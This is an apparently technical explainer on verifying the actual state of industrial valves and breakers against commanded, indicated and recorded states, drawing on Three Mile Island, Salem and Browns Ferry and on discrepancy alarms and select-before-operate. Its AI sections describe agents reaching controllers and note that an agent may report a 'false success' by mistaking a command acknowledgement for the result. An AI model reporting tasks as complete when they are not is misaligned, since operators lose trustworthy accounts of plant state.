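# Verifying the Actual State of Industrial Equipment Against Its Recorded State When AI Agents Issue the Commands

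## How industrial equipment is commanded, displayed and recorded

Industrial control systems are the computers, instruments and networks that run physical processes such as water treatment, power generation and chemical production. Engineers group them with building and transport controls under the name operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment. Plant operators rarely stand next to the equipment. They work from a screen with a database behind it, and they act as though both match the valves and pumps outside. Both usually do, but a screen can show a valve as closed when it is open, and plants rely on a range of checks to catch such differences. AI agents complicate those checks because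 an agent can issue a command and then assess the result from the same data that may be wrong.

The same few parts appear in almost every plant. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software gathers data from many controllers and sends commands to them. The operator display, or human-machine interface, shows the plant as a diagram and takes the operator's clicks. A setpoint is the target value that a controller tries to hold, such as a temperature or pressure. An interlock is logic that blocks an action unless specified conditions are met. The data archive, or historian, stores readings with their times.

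### One order to close a valve

A hypothetical motor-driven valve sits on the inlet pipe of a water tank, some kilometres from the control room. The operator clicks the valve's symbol on the display and confirms "close". The display passes the order to the SCADA server, which sends a message by radio or leased line to the PLC at the tank. The message sets one bit in the PLC's memory that represents a request to close.

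The PLC runs its program many times a second. On the next pass, the program reads the bit and checks the interlocks. One interlock might block closing while the upstream pump is running, because the pump would then push against a dead end. If the pump has stopped, the PLC switches on an output that energises a contactor, a heavy relay connecting the motor to its power supply. The motor turns the valve stem through a gearbox, and the disc moves across the pipe until it meets its seat. This can take a minute or more on a large valve.

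The return signal starts with a switch that the mechanism trips near the end of its travel. The switch completes a circuit into a PLC input, the program stops the motor, and another bit in memory changes to indicate "closed". A SCADA server polls its field devices at set intervals, for which NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples, so the control room doesn't receive the new value until the next poll. Then the server updates its database, the symbol changes colour, and the historian stores the value. If the plant keeps a written log, the operator adds the line "inlet valve closed, 14:05".

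"Closed" can describe any of four states. The actual state is the physical condition of the equipment, here a disc resting in its seat. The commanded state is the condition specified in the last command. The indicated state is the condition shown by a display or data point. The recorded state is the condition written in a log, a database, a drawing or a software model of the plant.

Only the valve's actual state determines whether the water stops. The commanded state changes to "closed" at the click, before anything has moved. The indicated state depends on a switch, a wire, a radio link and display software. The recorded state often copies the indicated state, including its errors, and keeps those errors after the display has changed. A drawing's only link to the valve may be the memory of whoever last revised it.

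Along the path there are many places where two of these can part:

| Place | What can happen | States that part |
|---|---|---|
| Link from SCADA to PLC | The order arrives late or never arrives | Commanded and actual |
| PLC program | An interlock blocks the order | Commanded and actual |
| Contactor, motor, gearbox | The motor has no power, or debris stops the disc halfway | Commanded and actual |
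| Position switch | The switch sticks, or trips before the disc seats | Indicated and actual |
| Link from PLC to SCADA | The link fails and the screen keeps the last reading, now a stale value | Indicated and actual |
| Display software | The symbol follows the order and ignores the switch | Indicated and actual |
| Screen during travel | The symbol shows "open" while the valve is still closing | Commanded and indicated |
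| Historian | The archive misses a brief movement, or attaches the wrong time | Recorded and indicated |
| Valve handwheel | A worker opens the valve by hand and tells nobody | Actual and commanded; often actual and recorded |
| Written log | The operator logs the order as if it were the result, or forgets to log a later one | Recorded and actual; recorded and commanded |

Some of these gaps occur even when nothing is faulty. With a 60-second poll, the screen can keep showing "open" for up to a minute after the disc has seated, so a person or program that checks two seconds after it seats can still read the old state.

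The fault in the display-software row is harder to detect because the records all agree. If the valve symbol follows the command instead of the valve's measured position, the command, the screen and the historian will all read "closed" even when the valve is open, and comparing them will not reveal the error. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a panel light showed the signal sent to a relief valve, and the operators took it to show the valve's position.

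### Changing a setting instead of moving a device

Closing the inlet valve moves a device, but many commands instead change how the controller will act from then on. According to NIST, operators and engineers also use the display to configure setpoints and control algorithms and to adjust parameters in the controller. Such a configuration change may be a new setpoint, mode, limit or piece of logic.

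Suppose a control loop keeps the tank's level near a setpoint of 3.0 metres. The PLC compares the level sensor's reading with the setpoint and moves the inlet valve to reduce the difference. If an operator lowers the setpoint to 2.5 metres, the PLC starts moving the valve even though nobody has commanded a valve position, and it keeps adjusting the valve for as long as that setpoint stands. A change of mode can be harder to notice. If someone switches the loop to manual, so that a person positions the valve instead of the program, the plant looks the same until the level drifts. If an engineer raises the high-level alarm from 3.5 metres to 3.9, the change has no visible effect until the water reaches 3.5 metres and the alarm doesn't sound.

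Confirming a change therefore takes different evidence for a moving device than for a setting. A device such as the inlet valve reaches an end position in seconds or minutes, and a sensor can report that position. A setting such as the alarm limit has no position, and feedback from the valve does not show whether the limit has changed. A setting's nearest equivalent to an actual state is the value that the controller's program uses on its next pass. To learn that value, someone has to read it back from the controller or observe how the plant behaves when the setting affects it.

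Settings can also change without a new command. NIST notes that control loops are sometimes nested, so that the setpoint of one loop depends on a value from another. In such a plant, the setpoint recorded at noon may differ from the one in force at 12:05, and both may be correct.

The physical key on a PLC can protect the program without protecting the values it uses. NIST advises plants to leave the key in the "Run" position unless someone is actively programming the PLC. On many models, that position blocks new logic but still lets the SCADA server write a new setpoint.

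### How an AI agent can reach a controller

An AI agent here means a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, defines the term more broadly as software that uses AI or machine-learning models, not necessarily language models, to process data, make decisions and start autonomous actions.

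A language model produces text, and a surrounding program turns some of it into tool calls, so an agent's reach into a plant depends on which tools it has. If a tool talks to the SCADA server, the agent's command to close the inlet valve can go through the same permissions, range checks and interlocks as an operator's. A tool can also send messages straight to the PLC in an industrial protocol, which bypasses any checks in the SCADA software but not the PLC's own interlocks. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) points out that older OT hardware has limited authentication and no encryption. A controller of that kind may be unable to distinguish an agent's message from anyone else's. The engineering workstation, which engineers use to load programs into controllers, gives the deepest access, because an agent that can use it may be able to rewrite the interlocks themselves.

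The command path may begin outside the plant. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), a news account of a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes the usual arrangement as an AI platform, a cloud host and the automation vendor whose equipment the system reaches. According to the survey report, no single party documents whether the combined setup can send commands into the control system. This seems to me the account's most awkward finding, because plant operators can hardly verify changes that arrive by a path they do not know about.

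CISA's advice would close most of these paths. It encourages owners to push data out of the OT network for AI systems to use, without giving those systems persistent access inward. An agent that receives only this exported data has no route for sending commands. CISA also places typical AI uses on the Purdue model, which ranks plant systems from level 0, the sensors and actuators, to level 5, the business network. Predictive machine-learning models typically run at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

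An advising agent reports what it finds and recommends a step, and a person gives the order. Emerson's product page *Ovation AI Agents*, for power and water plants, describes, for example, a start-up and shutdown assistant that detects a stalled sequence, explains why the steps are not progressing and recommends what to do next. Emerson says that operators stay in control and that some of its agents are still going through the release cycle. The page mentions analytics and machine learning but not language models, so the product may fit CISA's definition better than the narrower one.

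An agent that proposes for approval drafts the exact change, such as a setpoint of 2.5 metres on the tank loop, and software sends it once a person agrees. Krans and Idzikowski expect the next phase of adoption to include a similar process, in which agents test control logic in a simulated copy of the plant and engineers review the logs before anything enters the real one. An agent that writes directly sends the change without a person approving it. CISA tells owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

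These arrangements differ in who, if anyone, can notice a wrong reading. An operator who receives advice may know that the inlet valve sticks. An approver often sees only the proposed change and the same screen data that the agent used, and then one stale value misleads both. Approval also comes before the equipment moves, so it cannot confirm the outcome. When an agent writes directly and no one checks, the plant depends on the agent's own account of the result. That account may be a false success, in which the agent claims that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not.

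### How many plants have given AI write access

In the SANS survey, as reported by Help Net Security, 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI to automate OT, optimise production or control processes. Among operational deployments, 26% had a way to send data or commands into control systems, usually through the cloud. Respondents did not know whether a further 26% had one.

If the first 26% applies to the whole 37%, about one in ten surveyed organisations has AI with a write path. If the unsure answers are also a percentage of that 37%, nearly another tenth of those surveyed might have one without knowing it. The news account is unclear on whether "operational" includes pilots, and both figures would be smaller if it doesn't.

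A bigger problem is that neither that account nor SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), the institute's notice for a sponsored webcast on the results, states how many people answered or how SANS chose them. A speaker from OPSWAT, a security vendor, joined the survey's author, Michael Hoffman, on the webcast. The 696 practitioners cited in Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) answered a separate SANS survey by another author. Without a sample size, readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 26%, which is better read as a sign that write access exists in a real minority of deployments than as a measurement of how common it is across industry.

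The 26% also covers AI for process control in general, not language-model agents specifically. It would include a predictive model that makes small adjustments to a furnace temperature. Krans and Idzikowski, who work for an engineering firm that builds control systems, put most industrial agent deployments in the earliest phase, in which agents monitor conditions and flag anomalies for people to review. They give no count, but their judgement is consistent with CISA's description of where language models are usually deployed.

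A survey by Takepoint Research found a similar result for AI in OT cybersecurity, which includes uses such as threat detection. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a press release from one of the survey's sponsors, reports that 5.0% of respondents had agentic AI in production and 16.2% had a pilot or proof of concept. These figures do not directly show whether people or AI agents operate the equipment. More relevant to equipment control, only 11.9% of respondents had formally reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect the physical process, safety systems or the plant's ability to keep running.

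## What a position indicator measures

The "closed" symbol for the tank's inlet valve depends on one switch near the end of the valve's travel, but a plant could take its evidence from other points in the closing sequence. A command is issued, the actuator (the motor, air cylinder or electromagnet that drives the valve) receives power, the stem moves, the disc meets the seat, and the flow stops. Each event makes the next one likely but does not guarantee it. Evidence from later in the sequence is usually better because fewer parts have to work between the sensor and the water.

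| Evidence for "closed" | How a plant gets it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Command sent | A bit in the controller's memory, or the voltage on an output wire | The order never reaches the actuator |
| Actuator energised | A contact on the motor's relay, or the motor current | The motor strains against a jammed valve, or spins a broken gearbox |
| Stem moved | A switch or sensor on the stem or inside the actuator | The stem stops short, or the disc has come off it |
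| Disc seated | The force on the stem as the disc meets the seat, or a leak test | A scratched seat lets some water past, or the disc shifts later |
| Flow stopped | A flow meter in the pipe | The flow stopped for another reason, such as a stopped pump |

The later evidence tends to cost more. A light that follows the command needs no wiring to the valve, whereas a flow meter has to be installed in the pipe. Water moving through a single pipe shows that every valve along it is at least partly open, but a zero reading shows that a valve is closed only if something is pushing the water. If the pump is stopped, the meter reads zero even when the valves are open. An operator therefore needs to know whether the pump is running before interpreting a zero, and a calculation that combines several signals needs to include the pump's state.

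### Four sensors and the part each one observes

Most position lights get their signal from the movement of the stem, in the middle of the chain. Integrated Publishing's *Position Indication Circuitry*, a page from a training handbook on plant instruments, describes four devices that produce this signal.

A limit switch has two states, so it can show only whether the moving part has passed the point where an arm or cam trips the switch. A technician sets that point by hand. If the stem of a large valve travels 300 millimetres and the technician sets the "closed" switch to trip 6 millimetres too early, the "closed" light comes on while a ring-shaped gap remains around the disc.

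A reed switch does the same job without touching the stem. Two thin metal strips sit in a sealed tube with a small gap between them, and a magnet on the stem pulls them together as it passes. A row of reed switches gives the position in coarse steps.

The other two devices follow the whole travel. In a potentiometer, a contact attached to the stem slides along a resistor, and the output voltage is the supply voltage multiplied by the fraction of the travel covered. With a 10-volt supply and the stem 30% of the way up, the signal is 3 volts. A linear variable differential transformer (LVDT) has an iron core that moves with the stem inside three coils. Alternating current in the middle coil induces a voltage in each of the outer two. When the core sits in the centre, the two voltages are equal and their difference is zero. When the core moves by a distance *x*, one voltage rises and the other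 falls, and over the working range the difference is

*V*₁ − *V*₂ = *kx*,

where *k* is a constant for the device. The sign gives the direction. Integrated Publishing adds that an LVDT can also serve as a simple open-or-closed indicator if it has small secondary windings at either end of the stroke.

An LVDT is far more precise than a limit switch, and it can show that a valve has stuck at 40%, which a switch at each end of travel cannot. But the stem moves the LVDT's core just as it moves the limit switch's arm, so if the disc has detached from the stem, a reading of 0.0% is no better evidence that the valve is closed than a "closed" light. In many motor-driven valves, the limit switches sit inside the actuator's housing, even further from the disc. Gears turn them in step with the drive, so they measure turns of the mechanism and do not measure the stem's position directly.

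A false position signal can also disable a protection. The handbook page describes interlocks that stop a pump from starting while its isolation valves are shut, and others that switch the pump off if one of those valves closes. These interlocks use the same switches as the lights. If a switch wrongly indicates "open" when its valve is closed, the light shows the valve as open and the interlock lets the pump start.

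A point in the SCADA database named "inlet valve closed" may come from a limit switch, an LVDT or the command itself, and the name doesn't show which. A technician can find the source by tracing the wire on a drawing, but an AI agent or other program that reads only the data point can't tell where the signal starts unless someone has recorded it.

### Three Mile Island and the light on the close signal

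The best-known case of mistaking a command for a position happened at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* puts the start at 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m., with the plant at 97% power. A pump that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the others in the series stopped too. The steam generators use the reactor's heat to boil that water. Without the water there would soon be no steam, so the safety system shut down the turbine and the electric generator within two seconds.

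The reactor's heat now had nowhere to go, so the pressure in its cooling water rose. As designed, a relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates this pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell again, but it stayed open, and cooling water escaped through it.

According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the operators relied on the indicator light, which showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, and did not heed other indications. The leak ran for about two hours and twenty minutes before someone shut a second valve in the same line.

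Accounts of the wiring differ. In some, the light followed the command, and in others it followed the power to the solenoid, the electromagnet that works the relief valve's pilot. The two can be reconciled because power to the solenoid opens this type of valve and removing the power closes it, so the close signal is the loss of power. In both accounts, the circuit ended before the moving parts of the valve, and the Commission's wording is accurate.

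The plant had installed the light as a remedy after the relief valve stuck open about a year earlier, which may help explain why the operators trusted it. The Commission also blamed deficient training, which had left the operators unprepared, and found that they made improper decisions in what should have been a minor incident. Operators who suspected the valve could have checked it by shutting the second valve and watching the pressure.

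The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with a list of actions for every plant. The NRC's *Task II.D* summarises the part about relief valves. Item II.D.3 called on all plants with operating licences, and all applicants for one, to provide "positive indication of valve position" in the control room for the relief and safety valves on the reactor's cooling system. NUREG-0737, published in November 1980, sets out the detailed requirement and accepts either a reliable position detector on the valve or a reliable indication of flow in its discharge pipe. The second option detects escaping fluid, which the operators at Three Mile Island needed to know about, rather than the position of the stem or disc.

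A companion item, II.D.1, required tests to show that the valves would work under all operating conditions and in the accidents that plants are designed to withstand. Better indication helps operators notice a stuck valve sooner but doesn't keep it from sticking. The indication requirement covered only relief and safety valves on the reactor's cooling system, and a nuclear plant has many other valves.

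### A misadjusted switch at Salem

Auxiliary feedwater pumps supply the steam generators when the main pumps stop, which is the event that began the Three Mile Island accident. At many plants, a steam turbine drives one of them. A trip valve in its steam line snaps shut if the turbine runs too fast, and a person then has to latch it open again. If nobody does, the pump will not start when needed.

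Trager's 1984 report for the NRC, *Events Involving Undetected Unavailability of the Turbine Driven AFW Train*, reviewed five such cases from 1982 and 1983, two of them at the Salem plant in New Jersey.

On 11 August 1983 the water in a steam generator at Salem Unit 1 fell to a very low level, and the turbine-driven pump failed to start on the automatic signal. Its trip valve was shut, apparently since maintenance and testing on 3 August, when an operator seems to have pressed the "trip" button instead of the "stop" button beside it. The plant's licence allowed the pump to be out of service for three days, and it had been out for eight. The "tripped" light in the control room had not come on because the limit switch that fed it was out of adjustment.

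The adjustment of the switch was only part of the problem. Salem 1 had a light for "tripped" but none for "latched", so operators took a dark light to mean that the valve was latched. The light would also be dark if the valve had tripped but the switch was misadjusted, a wire was broken or the bulb was dead, and nobody in the control room could tell these cases apart. With a separate switch and light for "latched", a tripped valve with a bad switch would have lit neither light, which operators could easily notice and a discrepancy alarm could detect. The plant asked for such an indication and had someone look at the valve every day in the meantime. By 9 May 1984, nine months later, the change was still incomplete.

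On 5 October 1983, about an hour after a routine test of the pump at Salem Unit 2, an operator noticed that the remote "tripped" light for the valve was lit. The light was correct, although the worker who reset the valve had thought it was latched. That worker had turned the handwheel to engage the linkage but had not turned it back to complete the latching. Nothing on the valve showed its position, so confirming its state on the spot took detailed knowledge of the linkage. The plant then fitted a position indicator on the valve, hung instructions beside it and trained the staff who operate it.

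Two indicator lights can depend on a single measurement. At the Ginna plant in New York, a valve had a red light for "open and latched" and a green one for "closed". On 28 December 1983, someone on a routine walk-through found the valve tripped while the red light was still on. The plant concluded that a contractor had bumped the trip lever. Insulation debris in the linkage had then kept the valve from moving far enough to operate its limit switch. Trager points out that this one switch controlled both lights. The red light was designed to stay on until the valve was almost fully closed, so it could show only that the switch had not yet operated.

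Trager's report gives reasons for caution about adding more indicator lights. It rates the five events as minor because electric pumps were available each time, and it notes that some people think control rooms may already have too many indicators. After a similar failure at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the utility put up a sign illustrating the valve instead of adding a light. It also revised its procedures to require a visual check after each reset and had a worker document the valve's state once per shift. These measures take labour every day, but they do not depend on a switch being correctly adjusted.

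### Browns Ferry and the disc that left its stem

In the Salem 1 and Ginna cases, the switch failed to register what the valve had done. A harder case is one in which the switch works but a part beyond it is broken.

The Tennessee Valley Authority's *Licensee Event Report 259/2010-003-02* (2012) describes an event at Unit 1 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. On 23 October 2010, operators had shut the reactor down for refuelling. The fuel still gave off heat, which the plant removes through two cooling loops that can also inject water into the reactor in an emergency. At 14:17 the operators tried to start cooling through Loop II. The control-room lights showed the loop's motor-driven 24-inch valve, 1-FCV-74-66, as open. The pump ran, but the flow meter showed no flow. The operators stopped the pump after 110 seconds, and by 14:33 they had switched cooling to Loop I.

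When workers took the valve apart, they found the disc separated from the stem and wedged in its seat. The stem closes the valve by pushing its base directly against the disc. It opens the valve by pulling on a threaded collar, called the skirt, that screws into the disc's back. The manufacturer had cut the skirt's threads too small in the late 1960s. The utility concluded that pressure trapped above the disc during testing had held it down, and that the motor's upward pull had then torn the skirt out of it. After that, the motor could push the disc shut but could not pull it open. An "open" command raised the stem and changed the indicator lights, but the disc's position depended on the pressure and the water.

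The Tennessee Valley Authority dated the disc's separation to some time before November 2008, almost two years before the discovery, because performance data for the motor-driven valve showed no burst of the extra force needed to pull a disc off its seat. Loop II still cooled the reactor normally until operators finished that job and closed the valve on 13 March 2009. Presumably the flow could still lift the loose disc out of the way. The utility treats that date as the valve's last confirmed success and says that the plant most likely broke its licence conditions at some point afterward. The blocked path may therefore have gone unnoticed for up to 19 months, compared with the seven days the licence allowed.

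The plant had missed earlier chances to find the weakness. In 1983 it fitted a new disc to the old skirt without measuring the skirt's threads. In 2004 the utility classed the valve as "passive" because it normally stands open and open is its safe position, and so left it out of the testing programme for motor-driven valves. The utility later said it had misapplied the criteria. The same type of valve had lost a disc at Unit 2 in 1974, when vibration broke some small welds and the disc unscrewed itself and wedged in the seat. The cause was different, but that failure also blocked the loop while leaving the stem able to move.

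In 2011 the NRC issued a red finding, the most serious of the four colours on its scale of safety significance. The main concern was fire, because the plant's shutdown plan relied on Loop II if a fire broke out in the areas that house Loop I. The utility's first risk analysis rated the significance as low to moderate, but it left out the fire plan, and the utility acknowledged that including it would give a more serious result.

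The utility still argued that the loop would have worked. Its tests and analyses indicated that pressure and vibration would have freed the disc within seven minutes, soon enough for the fire procedures. That is hard to reconcile with the same report's statement that the plant had lost its ability to reach and maintain safe shutdown after such a fire, and with the repair, in which workers needed hydraulic jacks and heat to get the disc out. According to the utility, the disc was harder to remove by then because staff had run the motor through at least four more strokes before anyone opened the valve, and the stem had hammered the disc further into the seat. That is plausible, but it also means that nobody could examine the jam as it stood on 23 October, so the seven-minute figure is still only a calculation by the utility, which had the most to gain from it.

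Inspectors found the discs intact in the plant's other five valves of this type. The utility welded reinforcements onto all six so that they no longer depend on the threads, and began adding them to the testing programme. It also told operators to declare a loop unavailable whenever either of two valves, one in each loop, is not fully open.

### A broken stem at Unit 3

The joint between stem and disc has caused trouble again at Browns Ferry, in a different make of valve. On 3 March 2024, staff troubleshooting a steam isolation valve for Unit 3's high-pressure emergency cooling system noticed that its stem rotated too far. Tennessee Valley Authority's *Final Evaluation of 10 CFR 21 Notification* (2026) reports that the stem had fractured about two threads inside the wedge assembly that moves the discs, and that the valve could neither open nor close as the licence required.

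Finding the cause took two years. The supplier, Flowserve, told the utility in October 2024 that it could not determine whether a defect existed. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 04, 2025* (2025) gives two other firms' conclusions. BWXT concluded that the most likely cause was a brittle fracture under combined pulling and bending, in steel that had become less ductile after long exposure to heat. MPR Associates put more weight on a poorly fitting joint that bent the stem, and considered the embrittlement and excessive tightening to be contributing factors.

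In 2013 Flowserve issued a notice about failures of the pin in this kind of joint, and plants afterwards tightened the joints harder. If MPR is right, the harder tightening helped cause a different failure that also detaches the disc. In the 2026 evaluation, the other valves that may be at risk are those that were tightened this way, have stems of the same steel and run at 500°F (260°C) or more. Browns Ferry has 18 such valves, and the utility has not yet determined which it can rule out.

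Staff found the break because they saw the stem turn in a way that an intact valve would not allow. An ordinary open-or-closed switch does not measure that rotation. Neither notice records what the position lights showed, so the case can't be counted as a second example of a false light.

### The US rule on supplementing position lights

When a nuclear plant verifies a valve's remote position indicator, federal regulations now require it to supplement the lights with other evidence, such as a flow measurement, that gives assurance of where the disc actually is. This requirement is in Section 50.55a of the NRC's rules, which incorporates the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' operation and maintenance code (the ASME OM Code) for testing pumps and valves at nuclear plants. The NRC added the requirement as a condition on the part of the code that covers verifying remote position indicators.

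The condition is stricter than the rule that followed Three Mile Island. It covers far more than relief and safety valves, and a working stem sensor is not enough to satisfy it. This kind of flow check revealed the Browns Ferry failure in under two minutes. The check is harder to apply to a valve like the one at Salem, because a standby turbine draws no steam until someone starts it, so the test must also run the pump.

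A broken valve can also pass a flow test. If the utility's dating is right, 1-FCV-74-66 had already lost its disc when Loop II cooled the reactor in March 2009, and a flow test that week would have shown normal flow. The force data pointed to the separation months before the flow was blocked. Flow is the best evidence that water is getting through at the time of the test. But whether the valve will respond to the next command depends on the joint between stem and disc, and the force on the stem was better evidence of that joint's condition.

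## How a controller compares the command with the feedback

An operator who has just ordered the tank's inlet valve to close rarely watches its symbol until it changes, so software compares the position feedback, here the signal from the valve's switches, with the commanded state. If the two still differ after a set time, the software raises a discrepancy alarm. The comparison is only as reliable as the switches, but with it a tripped motor or a jammed disc sets off an alarm even if no one is watching.

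### The logic and its two alarms

Control software usually includes this logic as a ready-made block. For a valve with two end positions, it works roughly like this:

1. A command arrives. The controller checks the interlocks, stores the ordered state as the target, switches on the output and starts a timer.
2. While the timer runs and the feedback does not match the target, the block shows the valve as "travelling".
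3. If the feedback matches the target in time, the controller stops the timer and shows the valve as "open" or "closed".
4. If the time runs out first, the controller raises a discrepancy alarm.
5. After a match, the comparison continues. If the feedback leaves the target state without a new command, the controller raises a second alarm, for an uncommanded change.

AVEVA's *DiscreteDevice object alarm capabilities* (2024), a page from a control-software supplier's manual, lists both alarms and a third for a device that stays in the same state too long. The alarm in step 5 can detect events unrelated to any command, such as a worker turning the handwheel or a contractor bumping a lever.

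OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging industrial data, gives the discrepancy alarm a formal structure. OPC Foundation's *DiscrepancyAlarmType* sets out a target value, an expected time and an optional tolerance. If *r* is the target, *y* the feedback, *T* the expected time and *d* the tolerance, the alarm is due when, at time *T* after the command,

|*y* − *r*| > *d*.

For an open-or-closed valve, the tolerance *d* is zero. A nonzero tolerance lets the same alarm cover a change of setpoint. If an operator lowers the tank's level setpoint from 3.0 metres to 2.5, an engineer might allow 40 minutes for the change and a tolerance of 0.05 metres. A level of 2.60 metres after 40 minutes would raise the alarm. The alarm returns to normal once the value reaches the target, so the only record that a valve closed late may be a line in the alarm log.

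ISA-18.2, the American standard on alarm management, defines a discrepancy alarm as one that results from comparing the expected state of a plant or device with its actual state. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (IEC 62682, 2022) grew out of that standard, and OPC Foundation's *Terms* equates the IEC standard's "discrepancy alarm" with the one in OPC UA. An older entry in the international electrical vocabulary, Electropedia's *discrepancy switch* (1983), defines an indicator that shows any difference between the actual and indicated state of equipment. Both definitions use "actual" loosely, because a controller can only compare the target with the feedback, which is itself an indicated state.

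### Four readings from two switches

A valve with one switch at each end of its travel can give four readings:

| "Open" switch | "Closed" switch | Normal meaning | Faults that can give the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Open | The "open" switch has stuck and the valve is partly closed |
| Off | On | Closed | The "closed" switch trips too early, or the disc has come off the stem |
| Off | Off | Travelling | The valve has stopped midway, or both switches have lost their power supply |
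| On | On | None | A switch has stuck, or a short circuit imitates one |

When both switches are off, the logic needs a timer to tell a moving valve from a stuck one. It doesn't need a timer when both are on, because a working valve can't be at both ends of its travel at once. The manual *eterrapipeline Events and Alarms*, for pipeline SCADA software, includes an "illegal state" of this kind among the conditions that the software treats as abnormal.

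Many small valves have only one switch. If that switch indicates "closed", its off state is as ambiguous as the dark "tripped" light at Salem. The controller can still time a closing stroke, but after an opening stroke it has no evidence that the valve opened fully.

### A 30-second valve and a 36-second timer

Suppose the inlet valve takes 30 seconds to close, the PLC's timer allows 36, and the SCADA server polls the PLC every 5 seconds. The close command reaches the PLC at time zero, and the server next polls it at 3 seconds, then at 8 seconds, and so on.

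| Time | Healthy valve | Valve that jams at 40% of its travel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 7% closed | 7% closed |
| 12 s | 40% closed, moving | 40% closed, jammed |
| 30 s | Disc seats and the PLC receives "closed" | No change |
| 33 s | Server receives "closed" | Server receives "travelling" |
| 36 s | No alarm | PLC raises a discrepancy alarm |
| 38 s | No change | Server receives the alarm |

A reading taken after 2 seconds is the same for both valves. The server last polled 2 seconds before the order, so its data predates the order. Reading the PLC directly would remove that delay, but it would show at most that the valve had started to move. A reading of "closed" after 2 seconds is suspicious unless the valve was already closed, because a full stroke takes 30 seconds. Probably either the feedback just repeats the command or the "closed" switch is stuck.

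The server should receive either "closed" or an alarm within 41 seconds (the timer plus one polling interval), plus any delay on the link.

Running the timer on the server instead of in the PLC can cause false alarms. In the PLC, a healthy valve closes 6 seconds before the timer expires. If the server runs the timer, it receives the valve's "closed" signal after 30 to 35 seconds, so the margin can shrink to 1 second. If cold grease slows the valve to 32 seconds, the server receives the signal after 32 to 37 seconds, depending on where the stroke falls in the polling cycle. About one closing in five then raises a false alarm, while a timer in the PLC would raise none.

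The 36-second setting is a compromise too. A 31-second timer would raise an alarm whenever the valve ran more than about 3% slow. A 120-second timer would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would report the jammed valve 84 seconds later than the 36-second timer. If the half-open valve passes 50 litres a second, another 4,200 litres enter the tank in that time. Measured closing times, including some from cold days, are a better basis for the setting than the figure in the valve's brochure.

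False alarms make operators less attentive. The IEC standard, as quoted by the OPC Foundation, defines a nuisance alarm as one that sounds excessively or unnecessarily, or that stays on after the operator has responded. A "closed" switch near its trip point can cause nuisance alarms if it flickers when the pipe vibrates, because each flicker looks like an uncommanded change. OPC UA allows an on-delay, so that the alarm sounds only if the condition lasts, for example, 2 seconds, but detecting a real fault then takes 2 seconds longer.

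Polling can also miss a real movement. According to the *eterrapipeline Events and Alarms* manual, a valve can trip and re-close within a single scan, and the software logs such events if the engineer set up the point to detect them. DNP3, a protocol that many power and water companies use between control centres and field units, deals with this by storing changes as events. The DNP Users Group's *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (2005) explains that the field unit can report each change with a time stamp, either at the next poll or before it.

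### Selecting before operating

The timer starts when a command arrives, even if it is the wrong command. Early utility protocols packed commands into individual bits, and according to the DNP Users Group's *DNP3 Specification* (2002), a change in one bit could make a device operate the wrong switch. After some bad experiences, utilities required "I tell you twice" functions in their contracts, which led to select-before-operate.

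In DNP3, the control centre first sends a "select" message that names an output and the operation it should perform. The field unit checks the request and sends it back without moving anything. If the reply matches the request, the control centre sends an "operate" message. The field unit acts only if this message matches the selection and arrives within a time limit. Noise on the line would have to damage both messages in the same way to move the wrong valve.

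DNP3 also attaches two check bytes to every 16 bytes of data, so on a modern link the second message adds less protection than it once did. Engineers can leave it out, and the communication software supplier Software Toolbox lets them choose the method for each output. Selecting also delays polling. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021) notes that the next request after a select must be an operate, so its SCADA software meanwhile holds back polls to that field unit. If an operator takes 20 seconds to confirm, the unit's other readings all become 20 seconds older.

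The separate select and operate messages guard against corruption in transit, and a pause between them can give a person time to notice that the wrong valve is selected. Software can remove that pause. Inductive Automation's *system.dnp3.selectOperateBinary* documents a single script function that issues both steps. An AI agent using this function would be protected against a noisy line but not against its own mistake, because if it picked the wrong valve, both messages would specify that valve and therefore match.

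IEC 61850, a family of standards for communication in electrical substations, also has select-before-operate. Schneider Electric's *Control Models* explains that selecting also stops other devices from operating the equipment while the selection lasts. The standard separately offers "normal" and "enhanced" security, either of which can be used with or without a select. NettedAutomation's *What is "Control with Enhanced Security"?* (2015) warns that these names have nothing to do with cyber security.

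According to the product guide *Bay control REC650 2.2*, a device with normal security evaluates only the command, not the resulting position. With enhanced security, it also supervises the position and ends every sequence with a "command termination" message and a code that indicates success or the cause of failure. Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* also describes supervision of the status value and a termination message for every command.

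The manual *Line distance protection REL650 2.2 IEC* shows the messages for closing a circuit breaker, the heavy switch that connects or cuts a power line. The control centre selects the breaker, and the device acknowledges. The control centre then sends the operate order, and the device acknowledges again. The position value changes to 00, which means neither open nor closed, and then to 10, which means closed. The device sends the command termination only after the value reaches 10. The control centre therefore receives two acknowledgements before the position value shows any movement, and with normal security it receives no termination message.

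A program can easily mistake an acknowledgement for the result. WinCC OA, a SCADA package, gives operators response codes for "object selected" (50), "operation cancelled" (51) and "command successfully issued" (100). Code 100 confirms that the command went out properly. An agent that reads it as "the breaker is closed" reports a false success. If the device uses enhanced security, the agent should wait for the termination message, which covers only that command. If the breaker opens again a minute later, only an uncommanded-change alarm will show it.

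### Quality flags and stale values

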